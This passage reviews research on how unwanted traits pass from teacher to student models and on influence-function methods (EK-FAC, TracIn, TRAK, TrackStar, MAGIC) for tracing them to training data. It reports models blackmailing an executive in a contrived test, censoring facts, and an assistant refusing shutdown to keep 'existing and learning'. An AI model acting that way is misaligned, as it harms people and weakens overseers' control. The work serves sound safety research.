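*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found that unwanted traits passed from teacher models to students from different model families. The students were trained on a teacher's answers to 20,000 varied prompts, drawn in the same proportions as the prompts used to fine-tune Olmo 3. A developer could avoid most subliminal learning by training on answers from an unrelated model, but this result shows that unwanted traits can still pass to the student.

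One teacher, a Qwen model, avoided or denied facts that are politically sensitive in China. It denied about 44% of the documented facts on a set of test questions. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% before training. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training answers as containing China-sensitive material, and Conmy removed them. After training on the remaining answers, the student still denied about 35% of the facts.

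An investigator who searched this data for the student's false statements would find almost nothing, because the data barely mentions China. The censorship did not come from the Llama model's pretraining, since the rate was 1% before fine-tuning, but an investigator who had only the search results might conclude that it did. Conmy adds that follow-up work points to general political content as a possible cause, so someone who knows what to look for may be able to find the source in the data.

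For blackmail, by contrast, a search would have found a plausible but misleading source. The teacher, a Gemma model, blackmailed an executive in nearly every run of a contrived test. After training on its answers, a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did so in 26% of runs, up from about 5%, with rates between 21% and 31% across three seeds. Role-play seemed a likely cause, and 844 of the prompts appeared to involve it, but deleting them left the rate at 26%. When Conmy instead kept the prompts and replaced the teacher's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmailed, the rate fell to 8.7%.

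Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports the same pattern in Gemini 3 Flash, using 10,000 prompts. The student model often denied that the year was 2026. Replacing the answers that mentioned dates, about 7% of the total, removed the problem, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. This resembles the case where several sources are each sufficient to produce the behavior. Without those prompts, the student has no examples of how to behave in such situations, and it seems to generalize from the teacher's other answers.

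Researchers disagree about what the answers left after filtering contain. The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples of the trait. Conmy tested this with a teacher model that tended to express despair when repeatedly told it was wrong. A judge removed the 1,011 answers in which it found any sign of negative emotion, but a student trained on the rest still averaged 0.68 on a ten-point distress scale. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 answers and lowered the average only to 0.63, well above that of a student trained on a calmer model's answers. Nearly all the additional answers removed were borderline, so even milder ones may remain.

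Another explanation is that the student infers a whole character from the teacher's answers, including habits that the answers never show. Google DeepMind's results count against the simple version, that the student learns to be like Gemini in every respect. Which model wrote the answers affected negative emotion much less than it affected blackmail and date confusion. Conmy also tested whether the student was distressed only because it had come to believe it was Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google changed that belief but left the student just as distressed.

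### Finding a trait without its words

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked whether attribution methods could find a trait that filters had missed. They used datasets from earlier work, Phantom Transfer, in which a teacher model that favors a certain subject answers ordinary prompts. They report that an unsupervised method called GradDiff can identify the trait.

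Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives more detail, but it is a satirical summary written by an AI model, so its figures should be treated with some caution. It lists the four subjects as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. It reports that GradDiff, without being told the subject, picked out themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. If so, the data did contain visible traces of the subject. A word search would still have missed them, because a student's praise of the United Kingdom need not share any words with an answer that uses British spellings such as "colour".

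The team found the responsible documents more easily when it knew the trait. According to Barlark, the student originally mentioned the favored subject in 63% of its answers. The team replaced 1% of the documents with clean versions of the same answers. Replacing random documents lowered the rate to 61%, and replacing documents chosen by a language-model judge lowered it to 54%. Choosing them with MAGIC, which estimates influence by tracing gradients back through the training run, lowered it to 37%, and a variant designed for replacement lowered it to 31%. The gradient methods evidently used information that a reader of the documents could not easily see.

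These conditions were unusually favorable. Every suspect document had a clean counterpart, which a developer investigating ordinary data would rarely have. The same Gemma model was both teacher and student, so the results may not apply to Conmy's transfers between model families. Barlark quotes the researchers as calling the task unrealistically favorable, and adds that the methods were slow and expensive to run.

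### How common this is in ordinary training

Developers commonly train models on other models' answers, so such transfer has many opportunities to occur. The answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to Google DeepMind. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the subliminal learning study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

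There is much less evidence that this often causes harm in practice. Researchers deliberately gave the teachers their traits in the owl and Phantom Transfer experiments, and they chose the flawed code to see what effect it would have. Simon McCallum, another computer scientist in Mew's collection, says emergent misalignment is mostly not happening to public models. Google DeepMind and Conmy studied traits that did arise in real products, which makes their results more relevant. But both teams started with traits they already knew the teachers had, so their results can't show what share of traits teachers pass on.

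Some transfers failed. In Conmy's experiments, blackmail did not transfer to a Qwen student or a small Llama student, although the Llama model was probably too weak to handle the test. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained models on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was 45 points more censored on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. None of the students became more censored than the original American model. The study comes from a company that promotes its own distilled models. Its result doesn't necessarily conflict with Conmy's, because financial reasoning may reveal less of a teacher's politics than answers to 20,000 varied prompts.

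Rosser, Lee and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by fine-tuning an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 documents from its standard data and studying everyday habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 50 of the documents (0.2%) paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A search for the phrase would have found these documents and made them look like the obvious source. The team used several attribution methods to choose the 10% of documents most likely to have caused this habit. Training without those documents did not make the model say it any less.

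Many of these habits may have been in the model before fine-tuning began. When the team trained the untuned model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, including a tendency toward politically liberal answers. For several habits, starting the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay" was enough to eliminate the difference between it and the tuned model. Fine-tuning may have made the model act like an assistant, with the habits coming as part of that role. In such cases, a fine-tuning document is unlikely to be the source of the behavior, whether or not its wording matches.

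Unlike the other habits, refusing harmful requests did not increase when the model trained on coding problems alone. Removing the documents that the best methods picked out reduced refusals, and adding such documents to the coding data brought them back. The experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model with a LoRA add-on, and none of the habits was dangerous, so they don't show how often harmful behavior in larger models has a source that filtering can remove.

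## Influence functions and gradient similarity

The gradient methods that traced hidden preferences in the Phantom Transfer data compare how a training example changes the model's weights with how those weights affect the answer under investigation. They do not compare words. The idea goes back to the influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel described in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

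### Reweighting one example

An influence function estimates how a model's behavior on a query would change if one training example had counted slightly less in the average loss. The calculation first estimates how the trained weights would move, then how that movement would change the behavior. Scaling this small change up linearly gives an estimate for removing the example completely.

The mean of a list of numbers is a simple example because it is a model with one weight. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the average of the losses $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. At $\theta=4$, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The average loss has a curvature of 1, so $\theta$ falls at a rate of 6 per unit of importance the 10 loses. Each loss has an importance of 1/4 in the average, so removing the 10 should move the mean by −6 × 1/4 = −1.5. The mean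 of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the mean actually moves by −2.

| Number removed | True shift of the mean | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every estimate is three-quarters of the true shift because the method treats the curvature as fixed, while removing a number removes a quarter of it. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining 0.75 gives the true shift, −2. With 6,000 numbers instead of four, the estimate would fall short by only one part in 6,000. The estimates still rank the four numbers correctly, so the error doesn't matter here to an investigator who wants only a ranking.

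Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the general formula. Let $J$ be the average loss over N examples, $\theta^*$ the weights that minimize it, and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example z. If z loses importance $\epsilon$, the new weights minimize $J(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J=\epsilon\nabla L(z)$ at the new weights. Moving the weights by a small $\Delta\theta$ changes $\nabla J$ by about $H\Delta\theta$, where H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Solving for the movement gives

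$$\Delta\theta\approx\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Removing z completely means setting $\epsilon$ to 1/N. If f measures the query, such as the loss on a harmful answer, then

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Suppose the query in the example is the loss on a new number, 6. At $\theta=4$ its gradient is −2, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by −2 × −1.5 = +3. The loss actually rises by 6, from 2 to 8. The estimate has the right sign but is half the true size, partly because it treats a curved loss as a straight line. The 10 had helped the model predict the 6. Similarly, if removing a training example would raise the loss on a harmful answer, that example made the model more likely to give the answer. Some researchers calculate the effect of adding an example instead, which reverses the sign.

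### The Hessian and EK-FAC

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives the change in one weight's gradient when another weight moves. Its inverse converts a push on the weights into a movement. The same push moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat but only a little where it is steeply curved, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples.

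A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Inverting it would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang used an iterative method called LiSSA that never constructs the full Hessian. But each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can take thousands of steps, which the investigator must repeat for every query.

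Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced this with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It approximates the Hessian in several stages:

- It uses a simplified version, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as a straight-line function of the weights near their current values. This version never has negative curvature. Adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction, known as damping, guarantees that an inverse exists.
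- It ignores interactions between layers, so it can invert the table for each layer separately.
- Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of a signal coming in from the layer below and an error signal coming back from the output. EK-FAC treats these two signals as independent and stores a small table for each.
- It uses the small tables to find the main directions of curvature, then measures the curvature along each direction again from full gradients.

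A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small tables have only a million each. Sindlinger and colleagues skipped the final correction because in their experience it did not clearly improve attribution.

EK-FAC still requires computing a gradient for every candidate document. For a whole pretraining corpus, that takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues first tried to reduce the compute by using a variant of BM25 to pick the 10,000 sequences that shared the most words with each query. They found that this biased the results and could hide influence between texts with few words in common. For most of the work, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and used each sequence's gradient for many queries.

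### Dropping the curvature

Gradient similarity leaves out the inverse Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, $\nabla f\cdot\nabla L(z)$. This requires much less computation but can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query has gradient (1, 1). Document A has gradient (10, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 2). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 2. Dividing by the curvature, as the inverse Hessian does, lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 2. A has the larger gradient, but the high curvature means that the rest of the training data would keep the first weight from moving much.

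In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the score comes from following the training run. The method, TracIn, adds up how much the query's loss changed each time training used an example. A step of size $\eta$ on example z moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so the query's loss falls by about $\eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla L(z)$. Since checking every step would be slow, TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

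$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here t runs over the checkpoints. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the formula still assumes plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with optimizers that rescale the step for each weight. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often reduce computation by using only the last checkpoint. They also often divide each gradient by its length, because a few examples with unusually large gradients can otherwise look influential for every query.

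Even storing the gradients is difficult, because each one has as many numbers as the model has weights. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. These lists are short enough to allow a curvature correction. The correction is $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the matrix of shortened training gradients (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025). It gives less weight to directions that many training examples share. TRAK also averages its scores over several models.

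TRAK's accuracy depends on the length of the shortened list. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, TRAK may no longer separate influential examples from irrelevant ones if the list is too short. In the experiments in *TRAK*, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell, and the best length was greater when the average included more models.

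TrackStar combines several of these ideas and was built for pretraining data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* to search all 160 billion tokens on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar first divides each part of a gradient by its typical size, using the optimizer's existing estimates, so that a few unusually active weights do not dominate. It then reduces the gradient to a list of 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction similar to TRAK's and scales the result to length 1. The score is the similarity between the list for a training example and the list for a query. Developers can store the lists for the training data once and reuse them for every query.

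Chang and colleagues' main novelty was to estimate the curvature correction from the queries as well as the training data. Without this change, the top results tended to be passages that resembled the question's template. The same could easily happen when investigating a harmful behavior, because hundreds of queries may begin with the same instructions. An investigator might then find documents that resemble those instructions rather than documents that taught the behavior.

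### Differentiating through training with MAGIC

All of these scores are computed from a finished model or a few checkpoints. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one calculation, with the importance of each example as an input and the query as the output. The metagradient measures how the output changes with each input. The method calculates it by working backward from the final model. At each step, it reloads the weights and the batch of examples, then calculates how much those examples contributed to the query, given the training that followed.

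To see what this adds, suppose a program estimates the mean of the same four numbers by starting at 0 and moving halfway to the mean at each step, stopping after two steps. Its estimate goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3. In the first step, the 10 pushes the estimate up by (10 − 0)/8 = 1.25. The second step halves any earlier change, so only 0.625 of that push remains, but the 10 adds a new push of (10 − 2)/8 = 1. Its total effect is 1.625, so the method predicts that removing it would lower the result by 1.625. Rerunning the two steps without the 10's pushes lowers the result by about 1.78. The calculation doesn't require the program to have reached the true mean, and it accounts for when each push occurred.

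*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, because the method adds up the effects of individual examples. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, the predictions matched the results of retraining almost perfectly. The match got worse as they removed more, because the prediction is a linear approximation.

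Each metagradient takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation MAGIC needs grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the other methods need a roughly constant amount. An investigator can avoid some of this computation by averaging many harmful answers into a single query, though the result will not show which document affected which answer.

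MAGIC also needs a smooth training process, one where small changes to the data have predictable effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before applying MAGIC often fixes this, but the method then can't estimate the influence of the data used in those steps.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that the underlying technique works on models with up to 2 billion parameters, but long runs can still cause problems on much smaller ones. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation overflowed on the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters, and that the scores were close to useless after the researchers limited the size of the numbers. On a larger model, the scores were accurate over stretches of 100 steps, while gradient similarity at a single checkpoint was close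 to useless. For now, MAGIC is therefore better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

### What influence functions measure in a neural network

The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Although both assumptions hold for the mean of four numbers, neural networks normally violate them. Many different weight settings fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum.

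Bae and colleagues measured how much these problems matter by splitting the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

| Source of the difference | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Retraining starts from random weights, but the estimate starts from the finished model |
| Damping | The added constant keeps the weights close to their finished values |
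| Unfinished training | Retraining can change the model simply by training it for longer |
| Straight-line estimate | The formula extends a tiny change to a full removal |
| Inexact inverse | The program only approximates the inverse Hessian |

Damping, unfinished training and the starting point caused most of the difference between the influence estimates and retraining. For most networks, the other two sources were at least ten times smaller. Better approximations of the Hessian would therefore not make the estimates match retraining.

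The estimates do closely match the answer to a different question, which the team named the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights of the finished model and $h(\theta,x_i)$ its prediction on example i. The new weights are those that minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_i D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

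The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions, since D is zero when the old and new predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which amounts to forgetting it, and the last term penalizes changes to the weights. An influence function therefore estimates how a trained model would change if it partly forgot one example while staying as close as possible to its present state.

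A developer deciding whether to delete a file needs to know how the model would behave if it had never seen the file. An influence estimate may be close to that behavior if the file made a small, late adjustment, but it could be far off if the file started a change that later training reinforced. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions probably miss such large reorganizations of a network. Bae and colleagues argue that the estimates are still useful for finding influential or mislabeled examples, and can even be preferable to retraining when the retrained model differs mostly because it trained for longer.

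### Single examples and seed noise

Testing these estimates against retraining is also difficult because removing one example usually changes very little. In the invented case of the reckless medical advice, if the 300 advice-column answers contributed equally, each would account for about 0.05 of the 14 points. The five runs on the full data had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The developer would need about 35,000 runs with a single answer and 35,000 without it for that answer's effect to be twice its standard error.

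*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that noise from the starting weights and batch composition often hid the influence of individual examples. Few examples influenced a prediction consistently across runs, and the paper recommends trusting attribution scores only in those cases. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* likewise reports that agreement between predicted and measured effects fell sharply when only one example was removed.

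Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing one example is "not broken, just noisy" as a test. They argue that a method should predict how the whole distribution of models shifts, not which model a particular new run will produce. A weak correlation with a few retrained models may then come from noise in those models rather than errors in the estimate. In small experiments, they found that common attribution methods could predict the distribution well.

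The team also gives a new justification for influence functions that does not require the training loss to have a single minimum. Under assumptions about how training converges, they prove that as training runs get longer, the result of differentiating through them approaches the influence function for whichever minimum the run reaches, plus a term that depends on the flat directions around that minimum. In a small regression task, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the extra term hardly affected the predictions. This makes influence functions more credible for long runs that settle near a minimum, but many fine-tuning runs do not.

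MAGIC avoids the noise by fixing the seed and predicting what one run would have produced with different data. That is the right comparison for explaining an existing model. A developer who plans to train a new model with a new seed needs the average effect across seeds, because an example that matters under only one seed is a poor candidate for deletion. Ilyas and Engstrom say MAGIC can estimate this average by repeating the calculation over several seeds.

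### Influence functions on large models

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied the method to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In their best-known query, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, saying it would prefer "to continue existing and learning".

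For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of tokens with this answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about a coalition crisis in Israel. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. These shared few tokens with the answer but had a similar theme. A word search might therefore return results similar to the influence ranking for a small model but miss most of the sequences that rank highly for a large one.

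Other queries showed the same move away from shared words as models grew. When the assistant planned how to make paperclips as a superintelligent agent, one of the smallest model's top sequences only repeated the word "paper", while the largest model's top sequences were mostly about the dangers of powerful AI. In the smallest model, English text had almost no influence on translated versions of some queries, but its influence grew with model size. Famous quotations were an exception, since their top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical passages at every model size.

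The scores also suggested that most answers have no single source. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For eight queries that the team examined in the largest model, no sequence scored above 1. At a score of 1, adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Each answer contained far more information than a score of 1 represents, so many sequences must have contributed to it.

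Word order made a surprising difference to influence. One test used an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences influenced a query that asked for the name. Sentences that gave the description before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first had much less, and deleting the description from them made no difference. Order also mattered in translation. One passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, but reversing the order lowered it to 0.030. Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

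A possible explanation is that a network's lower layers process the words it has read and its upper layers form its predictions, so learning in one direction does not transfer to the other. But the experiment measured influence scores, not what models learn when trained on such sentences. An investigator who relies on these scores could miss a document that teaches the relevant association but states it in the reverse order.

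These results are useful for forming hypotheses about where a behavior comes from, but they don't prove them. The team checked its scores against the proximal Bregman response function and never retrained a model without the top sequences. It searched only part of the pretraining data and computed scores for only some of each model's weights. The answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores came from smaller pretrained models. The team also set aside many sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. This may make the remaining sequences look more meaningful than the full ranking would.

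### A failure to find harmful data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the methods on a case where the source was known. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. In the Llama 2 model, this raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.24% to about 90%. Training on harmless data alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples caused the increase.

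When half the examples were harmful, influence methods ranked a harmful one first more than 90% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 harmless examples, the success rate fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, depending on the method. Picking at random would have succeeded 8% of the time. For an answer that explained insider trading, one method ranked advice on recycling paper first, and two others ranked an explanation of linear regression first. The success rate was somewhat higher for the second model, from Mistral, at 10% to 21%.

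Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The approximations of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate for large models. Fine-tuning may stop before the weights converge, so it is unclear which weights the calculation should use. Most fundamentally, they argue, influence functions measure changes in weights, which can be large without causing a large change in behavior. They suspect that earlier successes depended on which cases researchers chose.

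The team did not test EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, so the results do not show that it would have failed on the same data. The third reason also applies less directly to the full formula, which includes the effect of the weights on the query. But the query is usually the loss on a particular answer, and the probability of one harmful answer can change while the overall rate of the behavior changes little. A newer approach therefore measures influence on a concept instead of a specific answer.

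Representation similarity, a simpler method, did much better in the same test. It compares the model's internal activity on a training example with its activity on the query, and it ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time with all three mixtures. However, the test counted any harmful example as correct, and harmful requests resemble each other, so a method that finds similar text will do well whether or not it measures influence. Such a method might rank harmful examples just as highly if they had no effect on the model.

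### Wikipedia edits and animal welfare

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied both TrackStar and MAGIC to 125 Wikipedia edits from a real campaign by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. The edits added material on animal welfare to articles, many of them about food companies and politicians. They tested whether these edits influence how language models handle animal welfare, using 80 questions on the subject and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

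The two methods used different models and partly overlapping sets of documents. For TrackStar, the researchers paired 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles and scored them with Llama 3.1 8B. The edited sections made up 68% of the top five results for the welfare questions and 52% for the general ones, where chance would give 50%. For MAGIC, they fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, using five seeds. The ten most influential documents for the welfare questions were all edited sections with every seed, compared with four to six of the ten for the general questions.

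The edited sections had a clear overall advantage in every run, but the rankings of individual documents were less stable. A section on one restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens reached the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others did so in three. The researchers therefore treat a document's rank as meaningful only if it recurs across seeds.

This advantage probably comes largely from the edited sections' subject matter. Questions about animal welfare share vocabulary and meaning with sections about animal welfare, so BM25 would probably have ranked the edited sections highly too. TrackStar's comparison sections came from the same articles, which controls for the company but not for the topic. MAGIC's random passages control for even less. As Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge, comparing the edits with animal welfare text by other writers would help show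 whether the campaign's framing matters.

The researchers also trained one model on the edited sections and another on the random passages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the welfare text, it was 8.4 for the model trained on the edits, 12.4 for the other and 11.9 for the original model. The researchers present this as confirmation that the edits have a causal effect. The abstract describes the welfare text as held out, but according to the methods section, both models were tested on the same two sets of text used to train them. If so, the result mainly shows that a model gets better at predicting text it was just trained on. The researchers did not test the models' responses about animals in conversation, or compare models pretrained with and without the edits.

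## What word matching and gradient scores find in controlled tests

The Wikipedia experiment could not separate influence from a shared subject, because nobody knew beforehand which documents had affected the models. Researchers can avoid this problem with tests where they already know the source. These tests usually use facts, because a dataset can record which sentences state a fact, and a good method should rank those sentences first. BM25 scores word overlap without using the model, yet it has often beaten gradient methods in these tests.

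### Stating a fact and teaching it

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark of this kind in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences whose facts were labeled in an existing dataset, and kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. A method scored 1 for a fact if the sentence it ranked first stated that fact, 1/2 if the first such sentence came second, 1/10 if it came tenth, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank.

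BM25 scored 0.776. TracIn, the gradient method that uses training checkpoints, scored 0.624 at best, or 0.677 when combined with a comparison of the model's internal activity. BM25 did better even though the test favored the other two methods, which had to rank only a few hundred candidates that always included the right sentences.

TracIn's score may also partly reflect similar wording. TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model had learned these facts, than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning run that taught them. It worked best on the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, although those gradients also carry some information from the rest of the network.

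The order reversed when the team invented the facts and varied the wording, with TracIn scoring a perfect 1 and BM25 scoring 0.877. Each of the 5,000 invented entities had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a question and the sentence that answered it often used different names. Using invented facts also removed the problem of saturation, which affects gradient methods. If a model already almost knows a fact, another sentence that states it produces almost no gradient for these methods to detect.

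A model may learn a fact from sentences other than the ones that state it. On the same benchmark, *TRAK* reports that BM25 was better than the TRAK method at finding the labeled sentences, but retraining without the examples TRAK picked lowered the model's accuracy more than retraining without the labeled sentences. Similarly, in an experiment with captioned images, removing the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's measured similarity between a picture and its caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for the 400 most similar examples.

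Chang and colleagues measured the two abilities separately, using 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion parameters. To test whether a passage affected the model, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They ran the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then on all 365 million passages of the model's training data. Gecko, in the table below, is a separate model that compares texts by meaning.

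| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Change in probability (points), Wikipedia | Mean reciprocal rank, training data | Change in probability (points), training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding text that states a given fact, but TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding text that makes the model more likely to output it. Even the Wikipedia sentences labeled in the dataset as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52 points.

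The one-step test somewhat favors gradient methods, because it measures something close to what they estimate. But using gradients does not guarantee a good result, since a version of TrackStar without its main corrections raised the probability by only 0.04 points on the training data. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again at the end, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out of training entirely.

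Many of TrackStar's top passages did not state the fact. For the model's answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor whose first name was also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns general associations from such passages, in this case between a name and a country, and uses them to guess. Other results were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

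Scores also depend on the size of the collection. TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 wrong candidates and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Success on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a pretraining corpus.

### Repeated documents and lookalikes

These benchmarks differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a method fails. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which changes one property of the data at a time.

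In CATT's first task, a 4-billion-parameter model learns about invented functions. One function, f7, returns the value v7 for every number. Both names are new tokens, so the model can only have learned the connection from CATT's documents. Claude wrote up to 50 documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated software tests. The model then had to complete "The output of f7(67) is", a wording that none of those documents uses.

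The second task teaches invented sorting rules. For example, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The question then describes a "valise" with a new combination of properties. The documents never use the word "valise".

If 50 documents teach a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that it places in its top 50. Random ranking would achieve a recall of 0.02 however many documents there are per fact. With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per function to below 0.1 with 50 documents per function. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

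The team also added lexical distractors, documents that look like the question but do not help answer it. Each was a single line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". This line copies the question's wording and ends in the same value but describes a different function. With these lines in the data, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero at every level of repetition, and EK-FAC's fell too.

BM25 did well in all these conditions. The function's name is a rare word, so it counts heavily in the score, and it appears in the question and in the documents that teach the function but not in the distractors. The sorting rules also have distinctive words, such as "strap". Harmful behaviors seldom have such words. For example, no word occurs only in the documents that taught a model to be reckless about insulin.

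*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for several uses of attribution, removed this advantage of BM25. It replaced names in the training evidence with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that the model learned a false fact and the words no longer matched. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, BM25 placed 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, while gradient similarity placed 63%. Comparing the model's internal activity, which requires no gradients, did as well as gradient similarity. Which method traces facts best therefore depends heavily on whether the benchmark leaves a distinctive word for BM25 to match.

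Two features of CATT make its results on gradient methods harder to interpret. Each run without distractors lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one document per fact but only 4 times when there were 50. Some of the fall in recall may come from the model seeing each document less often rather than from the repetition of facts across documents. The team also ran TrackStar without its correction for features that the queries share, although that correction had noticeably improved the method in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

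### How the ordinary loss hides the evidence

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how gradient methods score a document. A typical CATT document has about 250 tokens, and only a few of them state the function's value. Because the score combines the contributions of all the tokens, the many irrelevant ones can outweigh those few.

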